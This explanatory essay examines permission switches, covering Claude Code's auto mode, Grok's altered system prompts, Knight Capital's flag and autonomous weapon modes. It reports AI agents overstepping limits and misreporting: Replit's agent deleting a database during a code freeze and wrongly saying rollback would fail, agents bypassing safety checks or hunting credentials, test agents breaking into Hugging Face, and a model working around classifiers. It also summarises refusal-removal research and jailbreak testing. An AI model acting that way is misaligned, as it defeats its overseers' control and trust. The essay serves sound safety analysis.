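Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an opt-in research preview. Developers turned it on with a command-line option, and it was off by default in the desktop app. In August 2026 it became the default in Claude Code, and on October 22 Anthropic announced that new sessions in most of its other Claude apps would also use it by default from the next week. Both changes took effect without any action from users who had never opened the settings.

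Such a change can strengthen or weaken the barrier, depending on the user's previous setting. Someone who moves from bypass mode to auto mode gains a classifier, while someone who moves from Manual loses the chance to refuse an action. When Anthropic first described how auto mode works, it called the mode a substantial improvement for people who ran without approvals but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action, and said it was meant for the first group. Yet the August change mostly affected people on Manual, because those who had chosen bypass mode as their default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch.

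If ordinary users are no more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, Manual gave most of its users little protection. That is a fair argument for moving the average user off Manual. It is weaker for the minority who read the prompts, but a single default applies to them too.

Anthropic made some exceptions. Enterprise and API customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Organisations using the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. The company also had commercial reasons to want the switch. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and that the mode makes it more practical to leave its newer models running for hours.

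The best safety argument for the new default comes from Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. People may be less likely to turn off all the checks if they are rarely interrupted. If this holds generally, the share of sessions starting in bypass mode should fall, but the 25% figure predates the change, so it can't show whether that has happened.

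### Grok's instructions

Vendors also change settings by accident, or learn afterward that an employee has changed them. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Rewriting the system prompt changes the model's behavior within seconds, with no new training.

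Around 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that Grok's answers that week included the theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that had circumvented the company's code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes live. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorized modification for an incident in February. After the May incident, the company promised more checks on employees and began publishing Grok's prompts.

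In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. This time xAI said the cause was accidental. According to the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a July 7 update to another part of the software brought back instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted. They stayed live for 16 hours.

xAI blamed a faulty update, but Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that the company had itself edited the published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Musk offered a third explanation, that Grok was too compliant with users' requests. All three may have contributed, and an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered. But xAI was explaining its own failure, and a faulty update is easier to admit than an instruction the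 company had approved. Publishing the prompts let outsiders see the weekend's edit, though it may not help when old text reaches the model by another route.

According to xAI, neither the May nor the July episode involved retraining. The model could already write such posts, and a few lines of text were enough to make it do so.

### A reused flag at Knight Capital

A similar accident, with no AI involved, cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. At the time, the firm accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years before the accident.

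The code was part of a router, a program that takes a customer's order and sends smaller orders to the exchanges until it has bought or sold the full amount. One of the router's old functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

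Only a flag, a yes-or-no value attached to an order, kept Power Peg from running. In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, and it reused the old flag to switch that code on. It meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders arrived on August 1 with the flag set to "yes", those seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg.

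Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight unintentionally ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. Its final loss was about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2013), and settled without admitting or denying the findings.

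Power Peg was a small capability overhang. The router could do enormous damage, and the only thing preventing it was that nobody set the flag. Nine years without an incident were poor evidence that the flag was a strong barrier, because nothing had tested it. If Knight had deleted the code in 2003, setting the same flag on the same server would not have set off the runaway trading. The people who set it to "yes" in 2012 did what the new program required, but the flag had a new meaning on only seven servers and still turned on Power Peg on the eighth.

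Knight had reviewed its safeguards the year before. The SEC found that in that review Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. One of those controls was a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

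### Limits that agents cross themselves

People outside a company can sometimes change its settings too. Security researchers have made coding agents loosen their own approval settings, and vendors have changed their products in response. Add-ons are a more ordinary route. Soldani notes that a Claude Code plugin can start background programs and replace the main session's system prompt as soon as a user enables it. The user may not know that the plugin does either.

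Agents also overstep with no outsider involved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server. In others, agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to a computing cluster and tried to alter the structure of a production database. In the incident most like changing a permission setting, a command to release new software failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. Another agent got a login error and started searching files for other credentials.

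Anthropic attributes the logged incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursued the user's goal but took more initiative than the user would have approved. The log doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it can't be used to work out how often this happens. In August, Anthropic added three cases that auto mode had stopped. In one, an agent meant to set up read-only access to billing information chose a role with full administrative control. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, along with training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anthropic selected these successes, so they are weak evidence of how often auto mode misses dangerous actions, but they show how much an agent inside a company may be able to reach.

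In the best-known case of an agent crossing a stated limit, no setting changed. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service where an AI agent writes and runs software from a customer's descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. By SaaStr's account, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. After some queries came back empty, the agent deleted the production database anyway. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

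The deletion harmed SaaStr and the app was still being built, so "production" may make the database sound more established than it was. But Replit didn't dispute the deletion. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and said that it "should never be possible".

It was possible because the freeze existed only in the conversation. Replit had no way to enforce one, and the app used a single database for both testing and live data. According to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions to Claude Code likewise influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. In the formula for harm, a warning can lower the chance of an attempt, but it can't stop an attempt the agent makes anyway. Writing the warning eleven times may lower that chance a little further, but it doesn't add a second barrier.

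Claude Code's classifier partly enforces such instructions, though Anthropic warns that they can be lost during a long session. Replit responded mainly by separating the two databases automatically and restricting the agent to the test copy by default. This removes access, so it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Replit also added a planning mode that makes no changes, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

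Agents can get past enforced limits too, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were largely looking for answers to their cybersecurity test, which the company ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

### Who noticed, and what they could undo

In almost all of these cases, nobody wanted the harm. The cases differ more in how people discovered it and how much of it they could reverse.

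| Case | Did a person intend the change? | How it came to light | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode and broad allow rules | Yes, the user | The user knows; an employer has to log it | The setting, at once; the agent's actions, sometimes |
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes, somebody without authority | Grok's public answers | The prompt, but not what people had read |
| Grok, July 2025 | Not the return of the old instructions, by xAI's account | Grok's public posts | The same |
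| Knight Capital, 2012 | No; it missed a server | Unwanted shares piling up as the market opened | The code, but not the loss |
| Replit, 2025 | No setting changed | The user found the data gone | The deletion, by manual recovery |
| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | No; the agents broke through | A security alert | Access, but not the exposure of copied data |

Intent matters because a check designed to catch mistakes may not stop a determined person. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's disaster, and it probably would have, since the technician had no reason to hide anything. xAI required a review in May 2025, but whoever changed the prompt avoided it. Users who switch off approvals fall between these two cases. They act deliberately, and usually have the right to, but they do it for convenience and don't intend the accident that may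 follow.

Knight and OpenAI both had warnings before the worst of the damage. From about 8 a.m. on the day of the loss, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and had no connection to the router.

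In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what that activity meant, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. The alert that led to the full investigation came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs of this kind. For coding agents, Soldani notes that an organisation can export a record of every permission decision and mode change from Claude Code. An employer who checks the record could see who is working in bypass mode.

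Restoring a setting is usually easy, but it can go wrong when people misjudge which change caused the problem. Knight's engineers responded to the runaway orders by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so Power Peg started up on those servers too.

Replit's agent created the opposite problem by reporting that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback feature covers database changes, so the agent was wrong about the product it was running on. A user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. A rollback could not have undone part of Hugging Face's loss, because OpenAI's agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it.

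## How easily are a model's refusals and filters removed?

A coding agent's permission settings belong to the harness, so changing them doesn't change the model. Refusals are trained into the model itself, but in practice they resemble a permission switch. A developer first trains a language model on a huge body of text, from which it learns subjects such as chemistry, virology and programming. Later training rewards it for declining certain requests. This mostly changes whether the model uses its knowledge, and removes little of it. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) accordingly treat keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model as a separate task from training a model that has such knowledge to resist misuse.

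How easily someone can remove a model's refusals depends mainly on whether they have its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model not to refuse. A customer using a model hosted on the developer's servers can only send it text, and also has to get past filters and account checks. Some people inside a laboratory work with versions that have no refusals.

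### One direction and a few words

Research from 2024 suggested that a model's refusals can be removed while leaving its knowledge largely intact. While a model processes a request, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern in which those numbers rise and fall together. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each on which refusal heavily depended. Erasing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and barely changed its other abilities, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

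*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that the training mostly affected the first few words of an answer. A trained model was very likely to open with an apology or a refusal. If an answer started another way, the model continued much as it would have without the training. This would explain why many unrelated jailbreaks worked, since each only had to change the opening.

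*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later found several independent directions that affect refusal, so "a single direction" is too simple a description of the mechanism. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal signal that a request is harmful is separate from its tendency to refuse, and that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal without removing that signal. Qi and colleagues had also shown that the shallowness can be reduced by training a model on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The trained model resisted several kinds of attack better.

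Even so, refusals are not an effective barrier against someone who can edit the model, because removing a handful of directions is hardly harder than removing one. All these experiments used open models, most of them small by current standards, so they are weaker evidence about the largest closed models, whose developers have since changed their training methods.

### Downloaded models

Removing refusals from an open-weight model is cheap and permanent. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, on a single graphics processor for less than $200. Afterward it refused about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and kept its general abilities. Other researchers found at about the same time that retraining a model on ordinary, harmless data could also weaken its refusals, so a user may weaken them by accident.

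Most people don't need to spend even $200, because once one person has retrained a model and posted the result, others can simply download it. Bengio and colleagues report that many such altered models are in circulation, some adapted for specific harmful tasks, and that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The original developer can't ban these users or repair the copies, and usually won't know that they exist. Developers have tried to make open models harder to alter, for example by removing harmful knowledge from them, but in several studies retraining on fewer than 100 examples brought it back.

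An open model's refusals will still deter a user who asks once and gives up. If someone is willing to spend an afternoon removing them, protection has to come from something else, such as the model lacking the relevant ability or the attacker not having the necessary materials.

### What a hosted model puts in the way

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer might protect a hosted model. Users first prove who they are, which makes it harder for banned users to return. A classifier checks each request and rejects harmful ones. The model may refuse a request that passes. If it answers, another classifier checks the request and answer together before the user receives anything. The developer suspends and then bans users who repeatedly send suspicious requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks,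 and updates the model and the classifiers every 24 hours to block the ones it has learned about.

Claude Fable, the version of Anthropic's most capable model that anyone can use, has a similar arrangement for hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, a probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange as related to cybersecurity, a second model examines it, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. If it is, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The probe works only if it can detect what a request is about from the model's internal activity. If Zhao and colleagues are right that some jailbreaks leave the sign of harm in that activity, the probe may catch requests that the model has failed to refuse.

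Refusals and classifiers work best together when getting past each one takes a different trick. Suppose the refusals miss one harmful request in ten and the classifiers miss one in twenty. If the failures are unrelated, one request in 200 gets past both. But if wording that gets past the classifiers nearly always gets past the refusals too, the figure is close to one in twenty, and the refusals add almost no protection.

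Account checks also make failed attacks riskier for the attacker. Someone attacking a downloaded model can fail ten thousand times without anybody noticing, but on a hosted service each failure leaves a record and the attacker may lose the account. Anthropic requires 30 days' storage of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, however, eligible customers may use the model without that storage until Anthropic finishes a monitoring system that works inside the customer's own infrastructure. Checks made after the event presumably have much less data for those customers.

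Tests that allow only one try give a flattering impression of all this. An outside partner of Anthropic sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Real attackers persist. Bengio and colleagues cite results for models released up to July 2025 in which prompt injection succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each one would have needed only about a 7% chance of success:

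**1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52**

### How long expert testers need

A more demanding measure is the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a simple procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as it would with no restrictions. An attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new trick at each step.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measured how long its experts took to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they needed about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. They had still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

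Anthropic has used larger and less specialised groups to look for flaws. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a model protected by an early version of its classifiers, using questions about chemical weapons. In June 2026 it ran a bug bounty for Fable 5, paying outsiders for the flaws they found. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The paper compares four leading models under identical conditions and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help from each with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

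| Date of test or report | Model | Testers and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with early classifiers | 339 members of the public, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| December 2025 | Two unnamed models, six months apart | UK AI Security Institute experts | Universal jailbreaks after about 10 minutes and over 7 hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
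| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | UK AI Security Institute, a brief first look | Progress towards one |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI | Both held |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Each broke for under $300 |

The best-protected models are taking more hours to jailbreak, but the hours in different rows don't measure the same thing. The public needed thousands of hours in total to find one universal jailbreak, while the institute's specialists needed about seven hours for a different model later the same year. Most of the public's hours came from people who were never going to succeed. The institute's partial progress on Fable 5 in a short session is therefore at least as informative as the bounty's thousand hours without a result.

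Even if the thousand hours are taken at face value, they leave a lot of room. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate. If the average were one per 334 hours, a thousand hours would still produce none about one time in twenty:

**e^(−1000/334) ≈ 0.05**

So the result is compatible with an average of about 334 hours, which ten people would work in just over four eight-hour days. Anthropic also reported in June that government, private and internal testers had together spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If those hours were of similar quality, they would raise the bound several times over, but a well-funded group could still pay for that much work.

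FAR.AI's results matter more to an attacker choosing which model to target. Someone who can get what they need from Grok 4.5 for $300 has no reason to spend weeks on Fable 5. Weak safeguards at one company therefore limit how much stronger safeguards at another protect the public, at least for tasks that the less protected models can do. For tasks that only the most capable model can do, protection depends on that model's own safeguards.

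Much of this evidence comes from the company that sells the product. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and calls breaking the model's safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the UK institute did not test that model before its release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The institute did test version 5.2, but a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists that work under alignment, which concerns the model's own conduct, and not under resistance to jailbreaks.

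### The Fable 5 bypass

Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, 2026, and reports that someone had broken its safeguards followed almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model with prompts alone, and Anthropic's reply that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the pessimistic view that users had bypassed the safeguards within days.

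The report with the largest consequences came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it put export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to shut out foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1, which no developer can do once people have downloaded a model's weights.

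Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, so by that measure the bypass gave an attacker no new capability.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests in this margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behavior, and from universal ones. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was minor.

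This is a good answer to the claim that the safeguards had collapsed, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving it while its best product was off the market. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A comparison with weaker models shows what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but it is harder to establish whether a more determined attacker could have got more through the same weakness.

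Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but this is little evidence that it would block new techniques. The classifier also made the model refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### Models without refusals

AI labs keep versions of their models that never learned to refuse, usually called helpful-only models, because a refusal can hide an ability. If a tester asks an ordinary model to plan an attack and it refuses, it scores low even if it could have written the plan, so the score can't be used to argue that the model lacks the ability. For this reason, Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and it used a helpful-only version of its September model to test how well the model could run an influence campaign.

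Nobody has to jailbreak a helpful-only model, so its protection consists of controls on who can use it and what it can reach. Controls on what models can reach failed when OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face. A thief would gain only slightly more from stealing a helpful-only version than from stealing the ordinary weights, because removing the ordinary model's refusals would be a small additional expense.

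Companies also use more permissive models internally every day. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, and says these incidents made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million.

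### Fable and Mythos: one model, two levels of access

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in their field. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the more permissive safeguards are the only difference.

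Suppose a hospital's security team asks Fable 5.2 to turn a known flaw in its records system into a working exploit, to find out how serious the flaw is. The classifiers flag the request, and in most Claude applications Opus 4.8 answers it. If Anthropic approves the team for Mythos, the same request goes to the full model. The weights haven't changed, only the team's access status, which acts as a permission switch.

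The switch makes a large difference to what the model can do. For version 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the fallback leaves Fable with nearly the same hacking performance as Opus 4.8. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8, did so in 131. The gap is also growing. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Anthropic reports a score of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, released ten weeks later. An approval granted by mistake in November therefore gave access to a more capable hacking model than one granted by mistake in September.

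Anthropic sets the line between the tiers and has moved it several times. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that starting with such a broad filter avoided a delay of weeks or months. It later rewrote the filter's rules to let more harmless work through. Fable 5.1 began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocked searches in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. These distinctions are sensible, but each change alters what a very large number of people can do with a model that has already been trained.

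An attacker wrongly given access would need none of the effort that the jailbreak tests measure. In the formula for harm, the chance that the barrier is open would rise to nearly one for that user until somebody noticed. The attacker could be a front company, a dishonest employee at a genuine one, or someone with a stolen password. If Anthropic approved 1,000 organisations and was wrong about one in 200, five would have Mythos for the wrong purpose.

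Monitoring and the model's own training would remain, but the training may offer little protection here. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't check and to cooperate with misuse. That is a weakness in a model whose users already have grounds to claim authorisation. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and such actors are also the most able to pass a background check.

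The damage from a wrong grant has limits. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and with Mythos 5 it planned to lift the biology safeguards for researchers while leaving the cyber ones in place, so one mistaken approval need not open both fields. Anthropic can also withdraw access, but the user keeps any exploit they have already saved. A wrong grant is much easier to reverse than the release of open weights, but much harder to detect than a jailbreak, because a vetted customer's ordinary work looks like an attack. Anthropic says that who is doing penetration testing or similar work, and with whose authority, separates the legitimate case from the harmful one.

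### From a jailbroken answer to an attack

A common reply to the pessimistic reading is that a jailbreak produces text, and an attacker needs much more than text. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, reflects this. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools is level 0, whatever its other scores would be.

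In biology, getting an answer from a model is still a long way from being able to carry out an attack. Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on demanding scenarios. In one, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so although the model saved its users a lot of time, their plans probably wouldn't work. Anyone with a workable plan would still need materials and laboratory skill, which remain scarce.

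The reply is weaker for hacking, where an agent can carry out the steps as well as describe them. Anthropic still places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, in which large operations depend on human input, but says the model is getting closer to the higher one. The Firefox test also left out the browser's sandbox and some other defenses, so its 245 successes don't show how often the model could break into a real computer.

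Layered safeguards do have an advantage against long attacks, because a jailbreak has to keep working. Suppose an attack takes eight steps and the safeguards examine each one. A trick that succeeds half the time would get through all eight on a first try in only 0.4% of cases, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would do so in 43%:

**0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004 and 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43**

An attacker can retry failed steps, but on a hosted service every retry adds to the record. A universal jailbreak is therefore much more serious than a narrow one, and a developer can reasonably tolerate many minor ones.

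The value of a jailbreak also falls as other tools catch up. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Open-weight models speed up this decline. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. If it stays as short as it is now, filters on a hosted model will keep a given hacking ability from the public only for months, and their main benefit will be giving defenders time to find and fix the flaws first.

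## Which weapon programmes are held back only by a decision?

Armed forces used permission switches long before language models had filters. Some naval guns and air-defense missiles have had an automatic mode for more than forty years, and their crews decide when to turn it on. Some newer drones can choose a target by themselves if their owners let them. A number of countries could build a nuclear bomb but have decided against it. In each case a decision holds back an existing ability, and reversing that decision can take from a few seconds to more than a year.

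### Weapons with an automatic mode

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft close to a ship. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator turns on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than a human could. The Navy has deployed Phalanx since 1980 and recently used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

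Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on such weapons in 2023, says crews have used Phalanx safely for decades. That is broadly fair, though there have been accidents. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the nearby battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff and several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was killed.

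Aegis, the system that directs air defense on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, has four modes, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, the computer does progressively more of the work, but a person must act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special, Aegis launches at anything that fits criteria the crew has set in advance, unless somebody intervenes. A separate key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, can block every launch in any mode, so a ship in Auto-Special has a second barrier unless the crew has already turned the key to prepare for an attack.

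The Patriot, a ground-based missile system, can also fire with or without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one with a person's approval and one without. On March 23 a battery's computer labelled a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had very little time to decide. They trusted the label and fired, killing both airmen.

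On April 2, Patriot radars appeared to show an incoming ballistic missile. According to Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers brought from standby to ready so that they could fire if necessary. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. There was no missile, and the interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In the second accident, an order meant as preparation removed the last barrier because somebody had already removed the other one. Similarly, Knight Capital's reused flag was harmless on seven servers but disastrous on the eighth. Requiring a person's approval would have saved the F/A-18 only if that person had doubted the computer's label, and the crew that shot down the Tornado did not doubt it. In 2005, a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic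 and that crews had been trained to trust its software.

Still, there are good reasons to have these modes. A missile flying just above the sea may leave a ship's crew less than a minute to respond, and if a barrier stops the gun from firing in that time, the missile could sink the ship. The possible harm is also limited, because these systems mostly shoot at fast objects coming towards them, and a crew can turn the mode off after the attack.

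### Two sentry guns

The South Korean firm DoDAAM makes the Super aEgis II, a gun turret that can find and aim at a person two kilometres or more away in the dark. Its engineers told Simon Parkin, who visited the company for BBC Future in 2015, that they had originally designed the turret to fire by itself, but that customers had all asked for safeguards because they worried it might make a mistake. In the version Parkin saw, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command to shoot.

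This is an unusually clear example of a permission switch in a weapon. The company built the dangerous ability first and added the barrier later, at its customers' request. The customers' caution is encouraging because international law did not require it, but it is a preference that a customer might change if attacked. The evidence comes from the manufacturer, which had an interest in presenting its gun as capable and its buyers as responsible.

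Published accounts disagree about whether the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea, has a switch that lets it fire without a human decision. In 2007 *IEEE Spectrum* quoted an engineer on the project as saying that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but reported that the robot also had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision itself. In 2010, when South Korea was trying out the guns on the border, a company spokesman told *Stars and Stripes* that they could not fire automatically. The accounts may both be right, if the company removed the mode or if the spokesman was describing how the army had set up the guns. An outsider could not tell which by looking at the turret.

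### What the Pentagon's rule requires

The main US rule on such weapons is the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It does not ban autonomous weapons or guarantee that a human will approve each shot, though people often describe it as doing one or the other.

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. According to the department's summary, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and that the drafters left it out on purpose.

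In one of Horowitz's examples, a commander authorises an attack in an area where the enemy is jamming radio signals, and a pilot launches a missile. The missile then searches for a target with its own camera and image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz considers the requirement for human judgment met, because an accountable person authorised the attack and another launched the weapon. A policy requiring a person to approve the final target would forbid the same launch.

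Horowitz argues that older weapons, such as radar-guided missiles, already find their targets after launch, and that the AI version simply has a better seeker. The argument is strong for missiles that search for bombers over an empty ocean, where almost anything that looks like a bomber is one. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches for people in a town, and Horowitz accepts that judging whether a person is a lawful target would be far harder to automate.

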